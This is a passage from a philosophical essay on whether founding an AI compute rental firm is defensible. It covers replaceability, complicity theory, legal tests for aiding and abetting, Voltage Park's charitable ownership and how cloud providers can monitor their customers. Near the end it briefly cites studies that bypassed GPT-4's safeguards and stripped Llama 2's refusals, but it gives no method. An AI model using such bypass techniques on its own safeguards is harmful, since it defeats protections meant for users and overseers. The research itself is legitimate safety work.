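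The objection is correct within limits, but a founder who relies on it has to know a lot about the rivals. The low figures in the table depend on the rivals deciding independently, but real rental firms borrow from many of the same lenders and buy the same chips. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the boom continues and all nine rivals build, and a 10% chance that lenders panic and none of them does. Each rival still has a 90% chance of building, but a founder who already has funding would now add 25 megawatts on average, about 1,500 times as much as when the rivals decided independently. After the lenders' worries of autumn 2026, a shared failure is plausible.

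Developers' schedules may contain slack too. A company that has picked a release date won't move it because new compute put its researchers ten hours ahead. If releases move only in steps of a month, then by Kagan's reasoning those ten hours would have about a 1 in 75 chance of bringing a release forward by a month. Budolfson would want to know how close the developer was to the next step. A founder usually has no idea, so the average is probably the best available estimate.

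*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) gives a different reply to Budolfson. It argues that a buffer which makes one person's restraint pointless often gives a group just as good a reason not to bother, so there is no real conflict between what individuals and groups should do. This reply works for the ten founders if only three of them worry about AI, because the other seven would still build everything if those three stayed out. But if seven worry, they could remove 250 megawatts together while none of them could remove anything alone, and this real conflict is what makes the founder's excuse troubling.

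### When founders think alike or can make a deal

If all ten founders worry about AI and have read the same arguments, whatever persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest. Together they will build 1,000 megawatts if they accept that people do no wrong when someone else would have done the same thing, and none if they reject it. So a founder can't just predict the other nine decisions as if they were fixed, because all ten come from the same reasoning.

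Decision theorists disagree about whether this should change what a founder does. In causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter, and one founder's private refusal doesn't make anyone else refuse. In evidential decision theory, what the choice is evidence for matters too, so a founder who refuses should expect the others to have refused as well. Even on the evidential view, refusal is evidence that less will be built only if enough founders think alike. If only five of the ten do, the other five can still build all 1,000 megawatts.

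The disagreement matters less if the founders can talk to one another. Each could sign a promise to stay out that commits them to nothing until seven founders have signed. After that, anyone who breaks the promise adds 250 megawatts, so no signatory can say that building makes no difference.

At the same time, the founders would be more tempted to break the promise, because developers who can't get enough compute will pay more for it. An eleventh founder who never signed could also enter the market. Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit supply, so a group of founders might need a government to set the limit for them.

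Breaking the promise would also be unfair to those who kept it. Glover is wary of appeals to fairness when nobody carries an extra burden. If one person stops helping push a car, the others have to push harder, but staying home on election day doesn't make voting harder for anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, suggests in reply that unfairness might be bad even when it burdens nobody. A founder who breaks the promise has a weaker defence than the non-voter, because the higher prices come from other people's restraint.

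### Taking a job and founding a firm

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) applies replaceability to careers. If Sophie, a graduate, could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, and the next-best applicant would save nine, then her taking the job saves one additional life a week, not ten.

MacAskill argues that the same subtraction applies to harmful jobs. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and donates much of her salary, the company probably emits no more carbon dioxide than it would with another engineer, so nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks that if the world's poorest people understood this, they would all ask her to take the job.

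MacAskill treats a financial trader differently. Someone who takes a trading job may do no more harm overall than whoever would otherwise have taken it, but will make different trades and so hurt different people. Those people have a complaint against the trader that nobody has against Sophie the engineer. MacAskill thinks the trader's donations would have to do much more good than the trades do harm, unless the trader does less harm than a replacement would. Supplying compute is closer to the engineer's case because, if advanced AI endangers everyone, the same people bear the risk whichever firm owns the chips.

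But Sophie is applying for a job that already exists. If she turns it down, the employer hires the next applicant and production carries on. A founder creates the position, so if Volta's founders had never started the company, there would have been no vacancy to fill, and another tenant for Tydal would have had to arrange its own deal. Replacement is therefore slower and less certain for a founder than for an employee, even in a crowded market.

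Employees can also do a harmful job badly on purpose. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. A compute founder has little opportunity to do this. Volta's customer expects its capacity on time, and Volta owes rent even if the customer is unhappy. If the founder is better at the work than the likely replacement, the extra compute counts against the founder under MacAskill's own subtraction.

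MacAskill considers replaceability in asking which career does the most good, but he doesn't offer it as a general excuse. He rules out working as a hit man, drug dealer or concentration camp guard, however easily someone else could fill the post. Todd (2017) is more cautious and considers directly harmful careers a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem larger than the harm. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre about MacAskill's view adds the worry that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while harm that they share with others feels less personal. Each of the ten founders could easily think this way, and each also stands to make a lot of money by believing that the others would have gone ahead.

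Some philosophers think that even a correct calculation would leave something out. In a 1973 example from Bernard Williams, which MacAskill retells, George is deeply opposed to chemical weapons but is offered a job working on them. If he refuses, someone else will do the job with far more enthusiasm. Williams held that George's commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse, because a person's own actions are not just more events to add up.

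Glover compares this to a line from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel speech, in which the novelist accepted that lies may come into the world but would not let them come through him. Glover admires people who live this way but distrusts it as a principle, since other people may suffer when one person refuses to take part in wrongdoing. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but will free 19 if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Even Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

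George's case is harder than the founder's in one way, because his refusal makes things worse. If a compute founder stays out, a more reckless rival might step in, but on average there would be slightly less compute, or it would come slightly later. So a founder who thinks that faster AI is dangerous can usually stay out for the sake of both integrity and consequences.

MacAskill would reply that integrity can't require acting on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked at a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing so than he would have by refusing. This argument helps a founder who has a similar plan for the money, but not one whose only defence is that someone else would have built the firm, because that gives no positive reason to build it.

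### Are AI labs any harder to replace?

People have had much the same argument about frontier developers. In an online debate around the end of 2023, one side held that a few believers drive the race. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic set out to build human-level AI when most of the business world still thought it a fringe idea. That side compared their project to the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money, leadership and a shared goal in one place. It argued that if the three companies had closed, firms that cared only about profit might have taken decades longer to build human-level AI.

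The other side replied that the staff would start new companies and that rich investors already shared the vision. Inventions also rarely depend on one person. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, only just beat a competitor to patent the telephone. The other side argued that AI advanced when enough computing power became available, and that anyone who wanted to stop it would have to restrict chips.

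Events since then support the sceptics, who doubt that believers make much difference. Downloadable models now follow close behind the best closed ones, and leading developers have little trouble borrowing money. The believers may still have made a large difference in the 2010s, because people can be much harder to replace when a field is new than they are ten years later.

A related dispute is whether Anthropic should stop developing frontier models. Its defenders say that its rivals would carry on and it takes only one developer to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic should continue if its influence lowers the overall risk. Critics answer that if several people plan to murder Bob, it is still wrong for you to try, even if you are slightly less likely to succeed than they are. Defenders instead compare Anthropic to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critics'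 best reply is that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and nobody has asked the public for its consent.

The argument that founders with rare beliefs are hard to replace applies little to compute suppliers. Starting a compute rental firm doesn't require an unusual vision of the future, and many people already run such firms. Critics of Anthropic also argue that closing a company worth billions over the risk of extinction would shock governments and other developers into taking that risk seriously. Deciding not to start a rental firm wouldn't have that effect. Publicly giving up a signed contract might have some, though much less than closing Anthropic would.

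If progress depends on the supply of hardware, as in the argument about chips, then suppliers together matter a great deal even though each is easy to replace, like the ten founders. Whether a founder can be excused because someone else would have built the company therefore depends on who the rivals are. Infrastructure funds and bitcoin miners that have never worried about AI will build regardless of what the founder decides, so their plans do reduce the founder's effect. But if the most likely rival is another worried founder with the same contacts and the same argument, each may be building only because the other would.

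## How responsible is a supplier for what its customers build?

Suppose Red sells Pat a gun to murder Zed with, and Pat does so. Red shares responsibility for the murder even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, a paper on drug policy, uses this example and draws on the philosopher Gregory Mellema's work on complicity, or moral responsibility for helping someone else do wrong. By the same reasoning, a founder who expects a rival to take a contract if the firm declines it still has to ask what the firm would be helping its customer do.

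The most detailed account of complicity is in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher. On their view, people are complicit if they voluntarily contribute to someone else's wrong and know, or should have known, both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. They don't have to want the wrong to happen.

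People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit. In a later summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) call them co-principals and hold each fully responsible. If training a dangerous model is wrong, the developer's executives are co-principals. A regulator who could have stopped the training but didn't is complicit only if the developer went ahead because it expected the regulator to do nothing. Someone who buys CoreWeave shares from another investor may profit from the training without helping it, because the payment goes to that investor.

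### What makes a supplier more or less to blame

Complicity comes in degrees. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their measure of it as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the wrong itself. Responsibility depends on how freely the supplier acted and how much it knew. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't responsible for it, and so isn't to blame. Contribution depends on how much the help mattered, how directly it led to the wrong, whether the supplier can undo it, and whether the supplier helped make the plan. Shared purpose is how far the supplier wants what the wrongdoer wants.

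A supplier who cares only about money can still be to blame, since the first half of the formula doesn't involve shared purpose. The second half, which adds blame for shared purpose, ignores how bad the wrongdoing is. Taken literally, sharing a shoplifter's aims would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing suppliers that serve the same customer than for measuring anyone's guilt.

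Lepora and Goodin judge how essential a contribution is by considering all the ways the wrong could come about, weighting them by probability, and working out the share in which the contribution is necessary. In the earlier estimate for Tydal, there was a 20% chance that nobody else would have used the site during Volta's contract, so Volta was essential to having any compute there in about a fifth of cases. But Volta's customer would train its next model without Tydal in almost every case, so Volta contributes almost nothing if the wrong is building the model at all. If the wrong is building it too soon, Volta contributes by speeding it up by perhaps 0.4 days.

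In Lepora and Goodin's account, being replaceable reduces a contributor's blame but rarely removes it. They also count help as a contribution if it might have turned out to be essential. A back-up assassin is involved in a murder even if the first assassin's shot kills the victim, because the first gun could have jammed.

*On Complicity and Compromise* also argues that complicity needs to be justified but can be the right choice. A young soldier in a war-torn country once asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. The advice might protect his victims from disease, but she worried that it made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit. Hugo Slim's review quotes the book's conclusion that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation".

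### Taking part without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz starts with the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen flew. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that just as many people would have died if 999 planes had gone instead of 1,000, so each airman could say that he made no difference. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (Kutz, 2000), a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz objects that if only individual effects count, nobody is accountable for what people do together. He argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for all of it, whatever difference each one made.

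Kutz applies this to people who say they only do their own small part. His example is Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she just works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the Department's project. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, agrees with his conclusion but thinks he relies too much on psychology, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the organisation behind it.

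Volta's founders would have trouble passing either test if they said they were only in the property business. Their lease and financing both depended on having a customer, so there would have been no deal without an AI developer.

Lepora and Goodin think Kutz blurs the difference between participating in a project and contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin think knowingly contributing from outside is enough for complicity, so they would count as complicit some suppliers whom Kutz's main principle might miss. Kutz treats these cases separately, as facilitation, or helping others do wrong without intending to promote it. A founder who sells to a frontier developer but hopes that frontier AI comes later fits that description well.

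Philosophers also disagree about help that nobody ends up using. In *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007), a burglar's friend supplies a second set of tools in case the first set breaks. Kutz thinks the friend is an accomplice even if the burglar never uses the spare tools. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, holds that a person participates in a wrong only if they causally contribute to it.

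Kutz and Gardner would both say that a supplier contributes when its chips run a developer's experiments. Their disagreement would matter for a firm like Lambda if its delayed Texas data centre never opened. Kutz could still call Lambda complicit because it had stood ready to help. Gardner would need to show that the promise itself had some effect, such as giving Anthropic the confidence to expand.

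### Three suppliers compared

Lepora and Goodin's factors give quite different results for a firm that builds a site for one frontier developer, a marketplace that sells chip time without asking who is buying, and the company that supplies the site's electricity.

| Factor | Dedicated site | Anonymous marketplace | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the customer | Detailed | Almost none, unless it asks | Knows the site and often the tenant |
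| Freedom to refuse | Full | Full | Limited where the law makes grid companies serve everyone |
| Amount of compute it makes possible | The whole site | Some hours on some chips | The whole site |
| Ease of stopping | Hard for years | Easy, since each sale soon ends | Hard once the site is connected |
| Part in the developer's plans | Builds around them | None | None, unless it builds a plant for the site |

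Suppose training a dangerous model has a badness of 1,000. The dedicated site supplies about 2% of the developer's compute and its owner is fully responsible, so the first half of the formula gives 1,000 × 1 × 0.02 = 20. If the power company is 30% responsible and its contribution counts for half as much as the site's because it is less direct, the company scores 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 3. A marketplace that is 50% responsible and supplies 0.1% of the compute scores 0.5. The site's owner would score more than 20 if they also wanted the dangerous model built. All these inputs are illustrative.

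Powered sites are scarce, so the power company may be harder to replace than the rental firm, and its refusal would probably delay the developer more. The power company still scores lower because it has less choice and is less directly involved. A company that builds a power plant for a single AI campus, like the one planned for Nscale's site in West Virginia, has much more choice and should score closer to the owner of the dedicated site.

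The marketplace's low score depends partly on whether its ignorance is reasonable. In Kutz's *Complicity*, a gun dealer should check a customer's police record but sells him a shotgun without doing so, and the customer uses it to rob a bank. Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they could and should have made the effort to find out. A marketplace can hardly investigate everyone who rents eight chips for an afternoon, but it can easily ask for the identity of anyone who wants several thousand for a month. If it chooses not to ask, it should be nearly as responsible as a firm that knows.

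### Where supply turns into participation

Reagle treats a researcher who improves a facial-recognition algorithm as a contributor to the harm others later do with it. In this account, consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, because they shape their work around the wrongful use, while the researcher's algorithm has many uses.

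Compute is usually closer to the algorithm. The chips at Tydal could run medical research or a bank's fraud checks, and Volta could rent them to someone else when the contract ends. Bitdeer is further from participation than Volta, because it would presumably have leased its campus to any tenant who could pay. Volta put the deal together around one customer's needs, so it is more involved than an ordinary landlord.

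Lepora and Goodin would ask whether the supplier helps make the developer's plan and whether it adjusts its own work to keep that plan on course. They imagine one scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb and another who is paid to do a technical job on it to someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but their roles are very different. A rental firm that builds to a developer's specification is like the second scientist. It becomes more like the first if its engineers help design training runs, if it plans the developer's future sites, or if it takes payment in the developer's shares and so has a stake in its success.

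Most compute founders are therefore outside contributors rather than participants, so they are less responsible than the developer's leaders. But under Lepora and Goodin's conditions, they still have to justify their contribution if what the developer is doing is wrong.

### Knowledge and purpose in the law

The law on aiding and abetting contains a similar dispute over whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen. In Britain, it is generally enough to know that one's actions will assist a crime. Kaiserman quotes a 1959 English judgment that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be guilty of aiding the crime even if he doesn't care whether the victim lives or dies.

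Most American courts require an accomplice to act with purpose. In a 1938 judgment that Kutz quotes, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as something he wishes to bring about". A founder who knowingly supplied a criminal project while hoping it would fail could be guilty under the British test but not the American one. Training a frontier model isn't a crime in itself, so an ordinary compute supplier isn't guilty under either test. Lepora and Goodin's moral threshold resembles the British test, though they would assign more blame to a founder who shared the customer's purpose.

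Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China, accused Cisco of developing surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, so nobody could sue Cisco under that statute for aiding such violations. The vote was 6–3, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026). The court also held, by 8–1, that a separate law on torture doesn't cover those who merely aid it. The ruling makes it harder to sue American suppliers over what foreign governments do with their products, but it doesn't clear Cisco of moral complicity.

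### What public standards expect

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish between companies that cause a harm, companies that contribute to it, and companies whose products or services link them directly to it through a business relationship. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same three categories. It says that a company that has caused or contributed to harm should help to put it right, and that one that contributes or is directly linked should use whatever influence it has to change its partner's behaviour.

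The OECD (2026) applied these ideas to AI in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, approved on 26 January 2026. The OECD counts compute and cloud providers among the suppliers of AI inputs and expects them to look for and address harms connected with their business. But most of the guidance's examples concern companies that develop or operate AI systems, so a firm that rents out compute has to work out much of the detail itself. OECD Watch, a civil-society network, welcomed the general approach but criticised the guidance for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment.

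A firm that rents standard machines to a developer is probably directly linked to harm from the developer's models without contributing to it. A firm that builds machines to the developer's specification and knows about a particular danger would find it harder to deny contributing. This difference matters for harms that a company can put right, such as lost privacy, but much less for extinction, which nobody could put right. For extinction, the main issue is therefore the supplier's influence over the developer.

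A new rental firm has little of that influence once it has signed. Volta would struggle to threaten its customer, because it has its own long lease to pay for. It could have asked for safety conditions before signing, but a developer with other suppliers might have chosen one of them instead. Several suppliers could ask for the same conditions together. The OECD notes that credible joint efforts on responsible conduct typically don't breach competition law, so such conditions may be easier to defend than an agreement to build less.

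### Is there a wrong to be complicit in?

A supplier can be complicit only if its customers are doing something wrong, and people disagree about whether frontier AI development is wrong. Barnett and Andreessen would say that the developers are doing something good. If they are right, badness is zero, which makes the first half of the formula zero.

Some people who fear advanced AI don't object to building it. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, a set of working notes, Matuschak (2023) asks whether designing products around language models increases the danger enough that he ought to stop. He wants human-level AI in his lifetime, but developed more slowly or more carefully. Someone with his views would object to the pace of AI development, and adding compute contributes to that pace. A supplier could therefore be complicit in the pace without being complicit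 in AI development as such.

Developers often sincerely believe they are making the world safer. That belief may reduce their blame, but it doesn't excuse a supplier who doesn't share it. Lepora and Goodin argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the act is, not on how guilty the person doing it is. In their example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman. Jim kills her, but Sam is more to blame because Sam acts freely. Similarly, a founder who thinks a model is dangerous and helps build it anyway could be more to blame than a developer who sincerely thinks it is safe.

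A founder can't escape blame by refusing to think about the risks. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) discusses doctors at fertility clinics that sell ineffective extra treatments. A doctor who doesn't know that the treatments are ineffective, but should know given their job, is wilfully ignorant and still has a responsibility to act. A compute founder who has never considered the arguments about AI risk is in a similar position. A founder who has studied them carefully and concluded that the risk is tiny may be wrong, but isn't wilfully ignorant.

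Many founders will be unsure whether a customer's work is wrong. A founder who thinks there is a 30% chance that it is could count 30% of its badness, which would cut the dedicated site's score from 20 to 6. This fits Lepora and Goodin's view that a contribution should be judged by what the contributor could reasonably expect when making it. Founders could also consider conduct that more people would condemn, such as releasing a model that the developer itself considers unsafe. Suppliers are usually further removed from such decisions, because the developer makes many choices between renting the chips and releasing the model.

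A founder who concludes that nobody is doing wrong still has to consider the danger. If speeding up AI development by 0.4 days adds 1 in 90,000 to the risk of extinction, that counts against founding the firm. Complicity strengthens the case against founding most when the founder makes little difference, because it can be a reason to stay out however small the speed-up.

### What data-centre workers say

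Electricians have been debating their part in the data centre boom. Haskins (2026), in *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, reported on discussions in an online forum with about half a million visitors a month. Some members worry that AI will destroy jobs, or feel complicit in the damage data centres do to nearby communities. Others reply that it is a job like any other.

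An electrician in the American Midwest told WIRED that he no longer tells people what he does, because dates tend to go badly once he mentions data centres. He worries about scams and corporate greed, but he was willing to take a pay cut to get into the industry, and he was a manager within months. Another electrician, Ryan, avoids data-centre jobs because he doesn't trust the companies or the governments they work with. He can turn down jobs his union offers fairly easily, and he says he would find it hard to accept a data-centre job even after a long time out of work.

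Neither man's objections, as WIRED reports them, concern extinction or how soon advanced AI arrives, so people can share a sense of complicity while disagreeing about what the wrong is. Electricians usually have less choice than founders and each contributes far less, so an electrician who needs the wages and wires one hall has a much better defence than a founder who could have started a different company.

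Mark McManus, who leads the American plumbers' and pipefitters' union, made the replaceability argument for his whole union. He told Fortune (2026) that if it refused the work, "the data centers would still be getting built". That argument is good for a single pipefitter but weaker for a union. Google says that union members do most of the work on its data centres, so a joint refusal by the building unions could cause long delays, especially if skilled workers are already scarce.

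## Can a safety-minded owner do enough good to justify the firm?

A founder who accepts some responsibility for what customers build may still believe that the firm does more good than harm. Its profits could pay for safety research, and its chips could go to universities instead of frontier developers. A careful owner might also watch for dangerous uses, protect models from theft and cut off supply in an emergency. These benefits depend on the owner acting differently from a rival, so they could be large even if the rival would have built the same capacity.

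### Voltage Park, a cloud company under a charity

The closest real example is Voltage Park, a Californian firm that rents out compute. In 2023 it bought about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips for roughly $500 million, with money from Jed McCaleb, who had made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Cherney and Tong reported in *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* (2023) that a non-profit called the Navigation Fund owned the whole company and would receive any profit. McCaleb was not on the board of either organisation.

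The new fund received $1.309 billion in 2023 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a profile based on the fund's tax return. It put $900 million into Voltage Park, according to ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), which relays a Forbes report. ChainCatcher calls this a grant, but the fund's tax returns show only about $44 million of expenses for 2023 and 2024 combined, so the fund probably treated most of the money as an investment.

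Voltage Park's prices started at $1.89 an hour for one H100, when CoreWeave's started at $4.76, according to *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Customers could lease as many as 4,088 chips for a year, enough for large training runs. In its launch post, Voltage Park named Imbue, which was building AI agents, as a customer. It was also preparing clusters for Character.ai, a chatbot company, and Atomic AI, which works on drug discovery.

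Voltage Park stated on its website that its mission was to "advance AI capabilities and democratize access to cutting-edge computing". A founder who wants frontier AI to come later would see advancing capabilities as a drawback.

On 21 January 2026, Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Voltage Park, announced that Voltage Park had merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for building AI models. The merged company kept Lightning's name and its chief executive, William Falcon. Lightning AI said it had more than 36,000 chips and over $500 million in annual recurring revenue.

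The deal valued the merged company at more than $2.5 billion. The fund, previously the only owner, is now one of several shareholders. ChainCatcher describes its stake as significant but doesn't give its size or voting rights. At a $2.5 billion valuation, the fund would need about 36% of the shares for its stake to be worth $900 million.

### Could profits pay for the harm?

In theory, small donations might outweigh a small speed-up. On the earlier estimates, Volta's site at Tydal brings its customer's models forward by 0.4 to 2.4 days, so the world loses at most that many days of safety work. If the world spends $500 million a year on AI safety (an illustrative figure), the lost work would be worth $550,000 to $3.3 million.

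That estimate is too low, because a delay also gives governments and the public time, and extra money usually achieves less than the money already in a field. If paid research accounts for half of a delay's value, and an extra dollar does a quarter as much good as the average one, the founder has to give eight times as much, or between $4.4 million and $26 million. A tenth of Volta was worth $240 million at its August valuation, so a generous founder with that stake could afford to give enough even if this new estimate is several times too low.

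The money may come late or not at all. Lenders get paid before shareholders, and CoreWeave, a much larger firm, lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026. Volta's first contract runs for six years from about the end of 2026. If advanced AI arrives before the contract ends, money from the final years will be of little use. Selling shares early would solve the timing problem, but each sale gives up some of the control a safety-minded owner also needs.

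The founder might also have made money in another business. Someone who could have earned $100 million building power lines and donated it to safety research, but instead donates $240 million from a compute firm, has added $140 million by choosing compute. A founder who subtracts the harm that a rival would have caused by building the site anyway also has to subtract the donations they could have made from another business.

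Even if a firm makes a profit, the money may not go to AI safety. EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* cites a 2023 announcement that the fund would hire someone to distribute $20 million a year for AI safety. But Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, a profile based on the 2024 tax return, lists programme officers for criminal justice, farm animals and open science, and none for AI. The Navigation Fund's *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems* lists climate change, farm animals and criminal justice as its causes and puts its grants at more than $60 million a year. Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*, a grant listing, advertises an AI-safety programme, but the fund's own grants page, which the listing copies, adds only nuclear safety to those causes.

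The fund did support research into whether AI systems could be conscious, which concerns their welfare more than the danger they pose. It later transferred that work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Some of the fund's money may have reached AI safety work indirectly. Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund* lists $17.1 million in grants to Vanguard Charitable, which passes donors' money on to other charities, so it doesn't show the final recipients.

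The fund's other causes may well be worthwhile, but grants for farm animal welfare don't make AI safer. A founder who justifies a compute firm by its donations therefore needs a commitment that names AI safety and that later trustees can't easily change. This commitment is easiest to make before the shares are worth much.

### Can a charity use up the frontier's chips?

*Just Compute*, a post on an online forum, proposes a non-profit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the latest chips and let academics and charities use them. Researchers in AI safety, science and ethics would apply for time on its cluster. The post also claims the non-profit would slow frontier developers, because they are short of compute and it would use up part of the supply.

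Whether that works depends on what is scarce and where the researchers would otherwise have worked. Suppose the non-profit gives away 100 megawatts. If its users would have rented 60 of those from other providers, it adds only 40 megawatts to the demand for chips. In a tight chip market, about 91% of those 40 megawatts would come from other buyers, by the earlier formula. If frontier developers bear 30% of that loss, they lose about 11 megawatts.

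The table uses the same formulas and the same 30% share.

| Situation | Compute the researchers would have rented anyway | Change for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce | none | 27 megawatts less |
| Chips scarce | 60 megawatts | 11 megawatts less |
| Chipmakers have had years to expand | 60 megawatts | 6 megawatts less |
| Sites scarce, and the non-profit opens one that nobody else would have used | 60 megawatts | 16 megawatts more |

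In the bottom row, the non-profit speeds up frontier developers. It fills its new site with chips that would otherwise have sat idle, and its users free up 60 megawatts of older capacity for others to rent. To slow frontier developers when sites are scarce, it would have to take a site that one of them wanted.

The first three rows probably exaggerate the slowdown. Frontier developers have more money and better credit than most buyers, so they can outbid start-ups and universities for the chips that remain. If so, the charity mostly takes chips from the kind of groups it is meant to help.

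It would also be an expensive way to delay frontier developers. At the price in Nscale's contract, 100 megawatts cost about $1.6 billion a year. If all frontier developers had 30 gigawatts between them, losing 11 megawatts would delay them by about three hours, calculated the same way as for Tydal. That delay wouldn't justify the spending, though the research might.

One commenter asked why a charity should run a data centre instead of giving researchers money, which they could spend on any cloud or on something other than compute. The proposal's author replied that owning chips would make access more reliable and leave fewer chips for AI developers, whereas renting might only displace other cloud customers. But the author conceded that running a data centre was "likely way too much overhead".

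Another argument for ownership is that compute may become far more valuable if AI systems learn to do scientific research. A $10 million grant would then buy much less of it, while a charity with its own chips could keep giving researchers as much as before. Rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which gives this argument some support. However, a long fixed-price lease would provide the same protection without a building to manage.

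Voltage Park shows how hard it is to keep capacity away from ambitious developers. Its early customers included companies that trained their own models, and the merger announcement quotes Misha Laskin, who runs the AI developer Reflection AI, praising the new company's value for "frontier research and engineering at speed". The quote shows which customers the company hopes to attract, though it doesn't prove that Reflection rents its chips. Voltage Park's chips were under sole charitable ownership for a little over two years.

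### How much compute do safety researchers need?

Much useful safety research needs very few chips by the standards of a rental firm. The Center for AI Safety's free cluster once had 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The center's staff list studies that used it. One found an automatic way past GPT-4's safeguards, and another detected a model's lies by asking it unrelated follow-up questions. In a third, researchers spent a few hundred dollars to remove nearly all of the refusals that Meta had trained into Llama 2.

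The cluster once had 256 chips but is now smaller. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* documentation describes 80 A100s in ten servers from Oracle's cloud, so the centre provides free compute without its own data centre. When the cluster had 256 chips, the centre accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI-safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

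A commercial founder could make a real difference to safety researchers with a tiny fraction of the firm's chips. The centre's 80 A100s do roughly the work of 25 H100s, and Voltage Park began with almost a thousand times that much computing power. One per cent of Tydal would equal about 1,100 H100s, over 40 times the centre's present cluster. At the contract's average price, giving that up would cost Volta about $17 million a year in revenue. The founder would have to reserve the chips before signing the contract, though, because a customer that has leased a whole site won't expect to share it.

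NSF, the US government's main agency for funding basic science, announced that Voltage Park would contribute one million H100 hours to a national programme for researchers. That equals about 114 chips running for a year, or less than half a per cent of what the original fleet could supply in that time. The hours were also open to projects in health, climate and engineering, so only some of them can have gone to AI safety.

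A firm that rents out its chips cheaply has less money to donate. If Voltage Park had rented out every chip for a full year at $1.89 an hour instead of CoreWeave's $4.76, it would have given up about $600 million. The true figure would be much smaller, since chips sit idle some of the time and large customers negotiate discounts. A general discount also goes to every customer, including start-ups trying to catch up with the frontier. Charging everyone the market price and giving free computing time to chosen researchers would help safety more.

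A serious remaining objection is that none of this requires a new company. A donor who wants safety researchers to have more compute can rent it for them, as the Center for AI Safety does. Founding a firm is necessary only if researchers can't rent what they need at a reasonable price, and the experiments above suggest that they usually can. The case for a new firm is stronger for studies of very large models, which need hundreds of the newest chips working together.

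### What can a provider see and prevent?

Lennart Heim and colleagues' influential paper *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that compute providers should promote safety by securing the systems they host, keeping records of their customers, verifying what customers are doing and helping to enforce rules. It argued that a provider can usually tell whether a job is training or inference, and how much computation it has used, without seeing the customer's confidential data.

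Large jobs are hard to hide from the owner of the building. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). At 40% of their peak speed, Tydal's chips would reach that threshold in about four weeks.

However, the amount of computation is weak evidence of what a model can do or how carefully its developer has tested it. A developer can also divide its experiments among several suppliers, so that none of them sees the total. Even a diligent owner at Tydal would see only roughly 1% or 2% of the customer's compute, and the customer could use Tydal for inference while running its riskiest experiments elsewhere.

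A know-your-customer check, which establishes who is renting compute and why, would add little at a site with one well-known tenant. It matters more for a marketplace, where someone could rent several thousand chips through a shell company. A careful marketplace can require identification for rentals above a certain size and look for accounts that share payment details.

The Center for AI Safety has gone much further. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies* limit researchers to safety projects that staff have approved and require progress reports at up to three review points a year. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run. The centre refuses work that improves general capabilities and can suspend anyone who breaks the rules. Its users accept these terms because the compute is free, but a paying customer could leave. One Voltage Park customer found most providers interchangeable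 and easy to switch between, according to Sacra's *Nonprofit-backed Voltage Park pricing edge*.

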